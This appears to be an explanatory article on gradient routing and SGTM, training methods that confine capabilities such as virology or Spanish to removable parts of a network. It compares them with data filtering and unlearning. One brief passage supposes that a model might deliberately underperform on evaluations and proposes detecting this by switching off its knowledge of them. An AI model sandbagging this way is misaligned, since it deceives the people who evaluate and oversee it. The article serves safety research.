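# Gradient routing: training neural networks so that chosen capabilities can be removed

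## How gradient routing controls where a network learns

Gradient routing trains a neural network so that each piece of training data can change only the parts of the network that the developer has assigned to it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed the method in *Gradient Routing* (October 2024). They hoped that a developer could confine everything a model learns about, say, virology to one known region of the network, and then delete that region. Turner, who supervised the project, argued in a talk that month (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) that penalising a model for an unwanted skill may hide the skill without removing it. Turner's alternative was "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens." *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the idea to larger language models, building removable modules into models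 of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

### What ordinary training does

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The network processes an input in stages, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. Activations vary with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

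During training, software compares the network's output with the output it should have given and summarizes the error as one number, the loss. For each parameter, it then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The software changes each parameter by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate scales the step. The standard way to find all the gradients at once is backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backwards through the calculation, multiplying at each stage by how strongly that stage's output depended on its inputs.

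Most language models are Transformers. A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. It consists of a stack of layers with two blocks in each: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP), whose units, the neurons, process each token position separately. Every position carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, and each block reads that list and adds its own output to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying language models from the inside, gives the update for layer *l* in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) as

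$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

This procedure gives a developer no way to choose where in the network a skill ends up. The loss depends only on the output, so many different internal arrangements give the same loss. Backpropagation carries a correction from each example to every parameter that helped produce the output. In theory, no single coordinate of the residual stream should have a special meaning, but in practice some do, by accident rather than by a developer's choice. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into steps.

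Trained models are easier to interpret than many researchers used to assume, even though what they learn is often spread across many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. But choosing in advance where a network learns something requires changing how it is trained.

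### Weights on the backward pass

The change that Cloud and colleagues made is to backpropagation. Picture the network's calculation as a graph in which each node is a quantity and an edge runs from *v* to *u* whenever *u* uses *v* as an input. For every data point *i*, the developer gives every edge a weight α. The gradient at *v* is then

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \in \text{child}(v)} \alpha^i_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u} \, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}.$$

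Here *L* is the loss, *z*ᵢ is the data point, and the sum runs over all nodes that take *v* as an input. The tildes mark the altered gradients. With α = 1 on every edge, this is the ordinary chain rule, and training is unchanged. Setting α to 0 blocks the gradient along that edge, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative value reverses it, deliberately pushing the update in the wrong direction. Each node's gradient is computed from the gradients of the nodes after it, so blocking an edge also blocks the gradient to any earlier node that has no other open path to the loss.

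Gradient routing does not change the forward pass, in which the network computes its output, so every part of the network still processes every example.

Nobody sets billions of weights for each data point by hand. Cloud and colleagues put gradient masks on the activations of a few chosen layers, and used one mask for a whole class of data, such as all examples of a given digit. (Later work masks the gradients of parameters instead.) The extra multiplications cost almost nothing next to the rest of training. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the core of the method is one line, applied to a layer's activations `act`:

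```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The function `detach()` returns its input unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. In the forward pass, the two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is, so the output doesn't change. In the backward pass, only the first term has a derivative, which equals the mask.

A network with two parameters shows the effect. Its output is *y* = *a* + *b*, both parameters start at 0, the target is 1, the loss is ½(*y* − 1)², and the learning rate is 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to *y* is *y* − 1, which is −1 at the start. Since *y* rises one for one with either parameter, both gradients are also −1. An ordinary step subtracts 0.1 × (−1) from each parameter, which moves *a* and *b* to 0.1 and the output to 0.2. If we mask *a* for this example, its gradient becomes 0 and the step moves only *b*, to 0.1. With continued training,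 the ordinary network ends near *a* = *b* = 0.5 and the masked one near *a* = 0, *b* = 1. If we then set *b* to zero in each, the ordinary network still outputs 0.5, while the masked one outputs 0.

Routing can fail in the same toy network if other training data has already raised *a* to 0.4. Because *a* still contributes to the forward pass, the masked example needs only 0.6 from *b*, and deleting *b* leaves the 0.4 behind. Routing controls which parameters can learn from an example, but not which parameters the network uses to process it.

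Cloud and colleagues regard that as a strength. They contrast it with DEMix layers, an earlier design that sends each kind of data through its own expert module, so that one expert cannot use what another has learned. With gradient routing, the whole network can use a feature learned in any part of it. Their absorption hypothesis depends on this sharing. It holds that a region trained on labelled examples also takes up most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled ones.

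### Splitting the code for handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated gradient routing on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They used an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses each image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. They trained it on all ten digits, but masked the encoder's output so that digits 0–4 could shape only the top 16 numbers and digits 5–9 only the bottom 16.

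To check whether the two halves of the code held information about different digits, the researchers trained two more decoders, which they called certificates, each to rebuild every digit from one half alone. Training them did not change the code. If the main decoder can rebuild a 3 but the bottom-half certificate cannot, the bottom half holds little that a decoder of that kind could use to draw a 3. Over 20 runs, the bottom-half certificate had an average error per pixel of 0.08 on digits 5–9 and 0.32 on digits 0–4, for which it produced nearly the same blur every time.

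The split also required an L1 penalty, an extra term in the loss equal to a small constant times the sum of the absolute values in the code. When the input is an image of a 3, the mask stops the reconstruction error from adjusting the bottom half of the code. The bottom half still responds to the image, because the forward pass is unchanged and features used to draw a 5 or an 8 also fit the curves of a 3. The mask doesn't apply to the penalty, which shrinks all 32 numbers in the code. In the bottom half, the reconstruction error doesn't counteract the penalty on images of a 3, so those numbers fall towards zero for such images.

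The authors also tried other combinations. These are the bottom-half certificate's errors (the "penalties" are the L1 term and a minor one on correlation between the halves, which turned out to be dispensable):

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
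| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, digits 5–9 only, L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| No routing, digits 5–9 only, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that an autoencoder trained without the digits 0 to 4 still produces a code from which a decoder can rebuild them as well as it rebuilds the digits in the training set. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" for this reason, and their companion post, also titled *Gradient Routing*, describes such structure as hard to induce by any means. They also write there that leaving digits out of the training data cannot produce a specialised code. This is true without the penalty, but the fifth row shows that leaving digits out achieves most of the specialisation when the penalty is applied. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that routing beats simpler methods, though it does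 show that one network can train on all the digits and still keep two kinds of information apart.

The result also depended on tuning. With other settings, the certificate still did worse on the excluded digits, but the difference was harder to see. The same method separated two groups of 50 classes in CIFAR100, a set of photographs, but accuracy fell significantly. In the paper's brief checks, routing, rather than the penalty, appeared to cause the drop.

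In a later hobby project, *creating interpretable latent spaces with gradient routing*, Goldman-Wetzler extended the digit experiment by assigning each of the ten digits its own number in a ten-number code. The network was a variational autoencoder, whose standard loss already regularises the code, so it needed no extra penalty. The largest of the ten numbers identified the digit correctly 92.58% of the time, though Goldman-Wetzler trained the model several times to get one that behaved well enough for a demo. A commenter objected that this was close to a tautology, because the labels determined where the gradients were cut and the code would therefore line up with them. Goldman-Wetzler replied that the loss contained no term for the labels, so the specialisation was at least somewhat surprising, but agreed that the application had no practical use.

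The commenter has a point about digits, where every image has a label. The point would be weaker if routing a few labelled examples also moved related unlabelled material.

### One dimension for California

The second demonstration tested something similar in a language model. Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer Transformer with 303 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They routed a single token, "_California" (the underscore stands for the space before the word). At positions where the model had to predict this token, they set the gradient to zero on every dimension of the residual stream except dimension 0 in layers 6 to 18. Within those layers, only weights that write into dimension 0 could learn from those positions. The whole network learned from all other tokens as usual.

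A Transformer has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the more closely the final residual stream points along that vector, the more likely the token becomes. In a ranking of the vocabulary by how closely each token's vector lined up with dimension 0, "_California" came first. The next nine included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which had been routed. The top 300 also included Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds, along with Kerala, "timeout" and "villain". Some of this would follow from California's position alone, since language models tend to give related words similar output vectors. Even so, labeling one token determined where the model represented a broader concept.

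They then used the dimension to steer the model's text toward California. While the model generated text from an empty prompt, they added −30 to dimension 0 after layer 10. The value was negative because the California tokens happened to line up with the dimension's negative end. Four of the five altered samples mentioned California, sometimes nonsensically ("The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida"), compared with none of five ordinary samples.

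Researchers had previously steered language models by searching a finished model for a steering vector, a direction that represents a concept, and adding it to the residual stream, which changed every dimension. Here the developers knew the direction before training began and had to change only one number. This is no longer much of an advantage for steering, because Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons picked out of finished models steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do, with no change to training. The stronger reason to choose a location in advance is to be able to delete what is there, but adding −30 tests only whether a concept can be amplified.

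Ten short samples are also weak evidence, and they concern only one concept, which has an unusually distinctive name. Cloud and colleagues speculate that routing many tokens to many neurons could produce a network with transparent internals, but they suspect that naively giving each of many concepts its own region would lead to a high training loss.

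## The case for the bet and the 2024 unlearning experiments

Nobody can yet explain everything that happens inside a large language model. In *Selective modularity*, a research agenda that followed the original paper, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler (2025) argued that safety may not require a full explanation if developers can control a few properties, such as honesty, self-awareness or knowledge of virology.

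Cloud and colleagues also expect capabilities to be easier to separate while a model is learning them than to find and remove afterwards. One of them wrote on the forum LessWrong that it is probably too late once a model's ways of representing concepts are settled.

They suggest that routing might produce, for example, an AI researcher that knows nothing about human society or psychology, or a personal assistant that can operate a computer without knowing how computers work. They propose a "principle of least capability," under which the developer asks which risky skills each use or user needs and deletes the others. Trusted scientists could get a version of the model that keeps its knowledge of advanced virology, while everyone else gets a version without it.

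Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler also value being able to check that a skill is gone before a model is released, by trying hard to train it back in. No comparable test shows that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. The test may overstate how much of the skill remains, because even a little retraining can teach a model something new. A very capable model might also work out the deleted knowledge from what it reads while in use. They accept this possibility, but think that having to work the knowledge out would make the model less effective at causing harm and easier to monitor.

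The researchers say their agenda may fail. The structure that safety needs could reduce performance too much, or the properties that developers can control could turn out not to matter. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, supported the original work, along with the funding platform Manifund and the Long Term Future Fund. The Manifund money came from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and paid for the experiments on larger models.

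### Entangled capabilities

Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If a developer removes only texts about weapons from the training data, the model may still be able to work out the rest from textbooks. Removing everything relevant may make the model useless for biology. Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled. They argue that routing might help because the model can train on all the biology while the developer confines a narrower set of capabilities to one region of the network and deletes only that region.

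Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler concede in a footnote that deleting a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it. They claim only that routing plausibly offers a better trade-off between removing the capability and preserving the others. If virology and cell biology rely on the same features, no choice of mask can delete those features for one and keep them for the other. One LessWrong commenter thought that removing virology while keeping cell biology might be the hardest task they could have picked. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler hope that the overlap is smaller than it looks, and point to people whose expertise is surprisingly narrow, such as a pure mathematician who struggles to learn Python. But that is an intuition about people, and how far capabilities overlap in a neural network is an empirical question.

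### How absorption might work

Routing needs labels, and nobody can label every sentence in a training set that bears on virology. The bet therefore depends heavily on absorption, which Cloud and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis to explain their results. It has three steps:

1. Routing some labelled virology texts to a region creates features there that are useful for virology in general.
2. Those features also take part in the forward pass on unlabelled virology texts, so the model's errors on those texts shrink.
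3. Smaller errors produce smaller corrections, so the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features again.

The earlier two-parameter network, in which *a* and *b* start at 0 and should add up to 1, shows how this could happen. Suppose that every example belongs to the forget set but that the developer has labelled only a share *q* of them. A labelled example can change only *b*, and an unlabelled one changes both parameters equally. Over many small steps with the examples well mixed, *b* receives every update and *a* receives a share 1 − *q* of them, so *a* = (1 − *q*)*b* throughout. Training stops when *a* + *b* = 1, which gives

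$$a = \frac{1-q}{2-q}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2-q}.$$

With half the examples labelled, *a* ends at 1/3 and *b* at 2/3, so deleting *b* leaves an output of 1/3. Filtering would discard the labelled half, but the output would still reach 1 because the remaining examples are enough to teach the whole target. In the routed network, the labelled examples keep raising *b*, which leaves less error for the unlabelled examples to correct through *a*.

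This is a simplified illustration, with two interchangeable parameters and only one thing to learn. In a real network, features built from labelled texts might not help with unlabelled ones. The formula also shows why experiments need a control model, in which researchers delete the same part without having routed anything to it. With no routing (*q* = 0), *a* ends at 1/2, so deleting *b* still removes half the output. When *q* = 1/2, deleting *b* removes 2/3 of the output, but deletion alone would account for 1/2, so routing adds only 1/6.

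### Deleting trees from children's stories

Cloud and colleagues ran their most extensive test on a small language model with 28 million parameters. They trained it on 400,000 stories from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by a language model. Their forget set was every story that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or any of their plurals, which made up about 20% of the data.

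Their procedure, Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA), began by adding 64 neurons to the feed-forward block in each of the first five layers. During training on forget stories, the new neurons learned as usual, while the researchers weighted the gradients to the original neurons in those layers according to the word. For the most tree-specific words, such as "tree", the weight was −0.75, which reversed the original neurons' updates. Those neurons learned normally from "the" and at roughly a quarter of normal strength from "bird", which was about four times as common in forget stories as in the others. After training, the researchers deleted the new neurons and repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 64 retain stories, which usually took no more than two steps.

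They compared ERA with three other methods:

- **Data filtering** meant training a new model from scratch without the labelled forget stories.
- **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tuned a finished model so that forget stories produced a random vector in its early layers, while retain stories produced the same activations as before.
- **DEMix plus ablation** gave each layer a retain expert and a forget expert, used only one of them for any given story, and deleted the forget experts at the end.

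To simulate imperfect labelling, the researchers labelled only a random share of the forget stories and treated the rest as retain data. They then measured how much each method raised the loss on forget stories and, as a test of robust unlearning, how much of that increase remained after retraining on 64 of them.

With partial labels, ERA beat every other method, including filtering, on both measures, as would be expected if absorption occurs. Filtering removes only the labelled stories, so the model still learns about trees from the rest. However, ERA made the model worse on ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

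With complete labels, filtering was the most robust, as expected, since the model had never seen a forget story. RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining undid most of the increase. The 2024 research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* offers an explanation: RMU mostly works by adding a lot of junk to the residual stream when the topic is hazardous, and removing the junk mostly restores coherent text. In the October 2024 talk, Turner described ERA as much better than RMU after retraining. That is true of the raw losses, but ERA had also made the model worse in general, and the two methods tied once Cloud and colleagues corrected for this. Applying RMU after ERA worked better than either alone.

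DEMix failed whenever any labels were missing. Deleting its forget experts *lowered* the loss on forget stories. The forget experts had trained only on the labelled stories, while the retain experts had trained on the much larger retain set and all the unlabelled forget stories, so the retain experts were better at both kinds of story. The forget experts also couldn't absorb anything from the unlabelled stories, because they took no part in the forward pass on them. The equivalent in the toy network would be to train *a* alone on the unlabelled examples. Then *a* would reach 1 whatever *b* had learned, and deleting *b* would change nothing.

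The researchers ran the control that the toy calculation calls for. They expanded, ablated and fine-tuned another model in the same way but without routing, and deleting its extra neurons had a negligible effect. So routing was responsible for ERA's unlearning, but the control doesn't show what kind of effect routing had. The negative weights could simply have taught the original neurons to avoid the word "tree", which the new neurons then had to counteract. In that case, deleting the new neurons would raise the loss even if the model still knew plenty about trees. Cloud and colleagues worried about this "internal tug of war" and made a preliminary check. Compared with a model that had never seen the forget stories, ERA's loss was lower on the routed words and higher on the others. If ERA had merely suppressed the routed words, one would expect the opposite.

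The sample stories make ERA look less successful. When asked to continue a story about a big oak tree, the model that had never trained on forget stories wrote fluently about an oak tree called Bob who goes to the shop for thread. ERA's model wrote broken English, including "The squirrels sat squirrels on the branch". Two samples per prompt are weak evidence, but the squirrels and branch suggest that the model may have kept some of its associations with trees. Some of the rise in loss may come from damage to its grammar.

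### Virology in a larger model

The researchers then tried a more realistic target on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of web pages from FineWeb-Edu and mixed in about half of a collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. They routed 20 tokens, including "COVID", "DNA", "_virus", "_bacteria", "_cell" and "_vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

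After training they deleted those neurons, repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web pages, and tried to bring the virology back with 20 steps on two of the biology papers. The table gives the loss at each stage:

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology papers, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 (+0.171) |
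| General web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Cloud and colleagues call these results striking. The second row is the best evidence, because it shows that the effect reached well beyond the 20 tokens. A rise of 0.182 means that the final model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on virology papers, on a geometric average. The drop on web pages was about 3%. This is a measurable loss of skill but far from ignorance of virology. The researchers didn't test whether the model could still answer questions about viruses.

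Deletion alone raised the loss on web pages by 1.939, more than the 1.687 on virology, so the evidence for selective removal comes entirely from what the model relearned during the repair. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the two attempts at recovery were unequal, because the web-page training used many different examples while the virology training repeated the same two. Each of the 32 repair steps used 128 passages, or 4,096 in all.

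Cloud and colleagues agreed with the criticism. They had thought of the web-page step as a way to make the ablated model coherent again, and had noticed that it lowered the loss on both kinds of text. They reran the test by retraining the ablated model on its original mixture of web pages and virology, 12 times with different data. The loss on web pages returned almost to its starting level, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above it. They wrote that they had updated the paper, but the public preprint, last revised on 29 November 2024, still has the unequal test and the larger gap.

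The rerun is a fairer comparison and roughly halves the headline effect, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to routing. Virology was a small part of the mixture, and a model that has lost any 80 neurons per layer might recover common material faster than rare material. A no-routing control would resolve this, but the researchers reported one only for the children's stories.

### Could cheaper methods do the same?

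Gradient routing has to run throughout training, which is harder to justify if a developer could get the same result by adjusting a finished model. Another LessWrong commenter complained that the paper had left out several methods for adjusting finished models. The simplest was to fine-tune on retain data alone and let the model forget the rest. Another combined retain training with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. The commenter also suggested Potion, which is designed for cases where only part of the forget set is known. It searches an existing network for the relevant parts instead of creating new ones.

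The no-routing control addressed the first suggestion, and the commenter accepted this. On gradient ascent, Cloud and colleagues replied that RMU could represent all methods that don't aim at robust removal. The commenter disagreed, because RMU's noise seemed easier to reverse than the effects of methods that maximise the loss, such as TAR. The researchers had not known about the work on partly labelled forget sets and agreed that a comparison would be interesting.

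More fundamentally, they doubted these methods because they suspected that capabilities which the training objective strongly reinforces become "too deeply ingrained" to remove later without wrecking the model. They added that the smallest change that makes a model fail at a task may be quite different from the smallest change that stops it relearning the task. They also reported trying and failing to make ERA work as a fine-tuning method. That fits their view, but it could equally mean that ERA is a poor fine-tuning method. They acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient, and Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler later wrote that the paper had compared ERA with only a few methods in an artificial setting.

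Newer evidence favours their suspicion. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that 14 of 23 "unlearned" models still ranked the right answer first on most of the cybersecurity questions they had been able to answer before. It lists gradient ascent and TAR among the methods that seemed to suppress the answer only near the end of the model's calculation, which weakens the commenter's case for them. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study in which models that seemed to have forgotten something no longer appeared to have forgotten it when tested with reworded questions and strategic prompts.

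Neither study included a routed model, so they don't show that routing does better. Their results still mean that a developer can't assume an easy alternative already works.

### Settings and single tokens

Cloud and colleagues found ERA hard to tune. Its results depended heavily on which data they routed, which parts of the network they chose and what mask weights they used, which made it difficult to trade off unlearning against performance on retain data. This tuning may be too expensive for a large model, because each attempt requires another training run. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers gave a 40% chance that a modest change to the set-up would make routing much more stable and less costly, and saw no point in scaling up the method otherwise.

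Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler had found two improvements by 2025. Masking the gradients of parameters instead of activations doesn't affect learning in earlier layers, and it let them route in more layers with less damage. They also found it useful to occasionally train the model with the removable part switched off, so that the final deletion disrupted the model less. This needs care when labels are imperfect, because forget data that was missed in labeling could train the remaining network in the skill the developer wants to remove.

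In the language-model experiments, the researchers also chose what to route one token at a time, ignoring the surrounding words. This worked better than they expected, and it suits virology, which has a distinctive vocabulary, much better than honesty, since no particular word marks a sentence as honest. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler suggest using a classifier to judge whether a passage involves the concept, and routing more strongly the more confident the classifier is. But a passage that involves honesty will usually also contain many other things the whole model should learn, and they did not know whether a developer would have to separate the two first.

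## Routing compared with filtering the training data

The obvious way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. Filtering happens before training, so the developer doesn't have to change the network or the training code, and nobody can extract knowledge that the model never had. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are among the developers that already filter their training data, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025).

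O'Brien, Casper and colleagues provided strong evidence for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2026). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of them were safe enough to use in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks and scored no better than chance on hazardous biology when the prompt didn't list the possible answers.

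The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on threat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, for instance from a web search.

### Nardo's case for routing

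A filter removes only the documents it catches. Cleo Nardo argued in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (September 2025) that a capable model will learn dangerous facts from documents wrongly marked as safe, if those facts help it predict the text. Nardo expected routing to limit this through absorption, as long as the designated region was large enough to hold the facts.

Nardo's other main argument was that a single routed model can provide different levels of access. A developer who wants a version for every combination of *N* dangerous subjects would have to train 2^*N* filtered models, but only one routed model with *N* removable parts. Nardo listed 16 subjects, which would require 65,536 filtered models. No developer needs that many versions, so the number overstates the advantage, but training even five versions of a frontier model would be very expensive. Nardo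 also hoped that developers could detect deliberate underperformance by switching off a model's knowledge of its own evaluations and checking whether its behaviour changes.

Jack Sanderson replied that leading developers would probably choose based on performance, and routing performs worse. In the 2024 experiments, the more routing made a model forget the targeted capability, the more it damaged the model's other capabilities, while filtering did not have this tradeoff. Sanderson also pointed out that for models whose weights anyone can download, filtered models were known to resist relearning, but knew of no similar test of routed models. Sanderson thought the main benefit of routing was that developers could use it more often, because labelling some of the dangerous data is much easier than finding all of it.

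In the 2024 LessWrong thread *Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation*, one commenter doubted that such methods could ever get the alignment tax (the performance or computing power a developer gives up for safety) below tenfold. The same commenter said they would not be shocked if descendants of routing became essential to AI safety by 2030. Another noted that researchers had tried modular training before and it had never caught on, because a single combined network can share its parameters in the best way.

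The researcher who gave a 40% chance of a much better configuration expected it to lower the tax both before and after deletion. Scaling up would then take fairly little effort, because the method would need no more tuning than ordinary training. The researcher's colleagues apparently thought this was plausible but less likely.

### Masking parameters instead of activations

Shilov and colleagues tested the switch from activation masks to parameter masks in a method called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). In every layer they reserve a few neurons and attention heads for the forget set. These are the forget parameters, and everything else in the network counts as retain parameters. They sort the training data into three classes, so that a classifier only has to label the text it is confident about:

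| Data | Forward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Updated | Not updated |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Updated | Updated |
| Labelled retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Not updated | Updated |

In the last row, the model trains with its removable part switched off, which softens the final deletion.

A single neuron shows why it matters what the mask applies to. Suppose the neuron receives *x*, computes *h* = *w*₁*x*, and passes on *y* = *w*₂*h*. (Real neurons also apply a nonlinear function, which doesn't affect the point.) Backpropagation gives

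$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,w_2\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,w_2\,w_1.$$

The 2024 method sets the gradient at the activation *h* to zero. This stops *w*₁ from learning, but the gradient for *w*₂ doesn't pass through *h*, so *w*₂ still learns from the forget text. Zeroing the gradient at *h* also makes ∂*L*/∂*x* zero, so earlier layers get no correction through this neuron. Even the forget parameters in those layers then learn from an incomplete gradient, which disrupts training. SGTM calculates all three gradients as usual, then discards the updates to *w*₁ and *w*₂. Earlier layers therefore receive the full correction, and neither weight learns from the example.

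The 2024 method also left some layers unmasked. A commenter under Nardo's post estimated about a 63% chance that a routed network would still learn a significant amount of the unwanted behaviour, because gradients flowing back through the designated region would train the layers before it. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by masking the retain parameters in every layer, but those parameters can still learn the behaviour from unlabelled text.

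### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters. They trained it on the TinyStories children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They moved some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data to imitate a poor classifier and measure how much unlabelled text teaches the rest of the network.

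Filtering removed Spanish as thoroughly as SGTM only when the labels caught every Spanish story. When the labels missed 1% of those stories, SGTM still removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter, but the SGTM model's English was only about as good as the perfectly filtered model's was 80% of the way through training. At every error rate, SGTM removed Spanish more thoroughly and preserved English better than the 2024 form of routing.

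The researchers then expressed the remaining Spanish as an amount of training data. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked up how much Spanish gave the same loss as SGTM after deletion. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, SGTM trained on 144 million tokens of undiscovered forget data. It ended up predicting Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the two:

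$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7%. For filtering it is 100% by definition, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter missed.

Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% until the labels missed more than 40% of the Spanish. Across four model sizes, starting at 8 million parameters, larger models leaked less. Filtering may get harder as models grow, because other researchers have found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant regardless of its size.

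The true leakage may be higher. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to certain words, which raises the loss even if the model retains much of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. In their other tests, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by training a small adjustment for each token in the vocabulary, but they did not apply the correction when they measured leakage. They also chose the missing labels at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as unusual topics or phrasing. Labelled examples of other kinds might do less to absorb those.

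Shilov and colleagues also tested directly for absorption. They took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories with all masks switched off, and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters relative to their size. Spanish stories mostly changed the forget parameters, while English stories mostly changed the retain parameters. This supports the idea that unlabelled examples mostly update the same parameters as labelled examples of the same kind.

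However, absorption should also mean that the retain parameters learn little from Spanish, and the evidence for this is weaker. Spanish stories produced updates to these parameters that were almost as large as those from English stories. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

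In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier and added no artificial errors, but the labels were still imperfect because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

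Each loss was converted into a compute penalty, which is how much less training compute an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. A 99% penalty on biology means that the ordinary model reached the same loss with 1% of its training compute. A negative penalty means that the method did better than ordinary training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
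|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

The paper also gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6%, and both figures are far below tenfold. The 2024 form of routing did much worse in the same test. It finished about where the weakly filtered model had been after 20% of its training, which is roughly a fivefold penalty. SGTM therefore achieved, at least in small models, the improvement that one of the original researchers had given 40% odds.

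Sanderson was still right about performance, as the filtered models were better at general knowledge than the ordinary model. They used the same computing power to train on more general text. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects, but the weak filter removed nearly as much biology as SGTM and did much less damage. Given these results, most developers would choose the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering looks practical here, but expect it to work less well for frontier models, which may learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses.

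The last column of the table gives the results of the test that Sanderson had found missing. The researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the ordinary model at biology. The model treated with RMU, which adjusts a finished model, took only 50 steps. The SGTM model took 350, or about 92 million tokens of biology, so it resisted relearning about as well as the models trained on filtered data.

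A generally damaged model might also relearn slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was no better than SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, so general damage doesn't explain its resistance to relearning. SGTM's loss on biology did fall faster at first, which suggests that it had hidden some of the knowledge instead of removing it.

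These results all measure loss on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and a high loss doesn't prove that a capability is gone. Biology made up nearly 4% of the training data, probably more than truly hazardous material would. Shilov and colleagues expect that their models, like filtered ones, could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

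### One model with several removable modules

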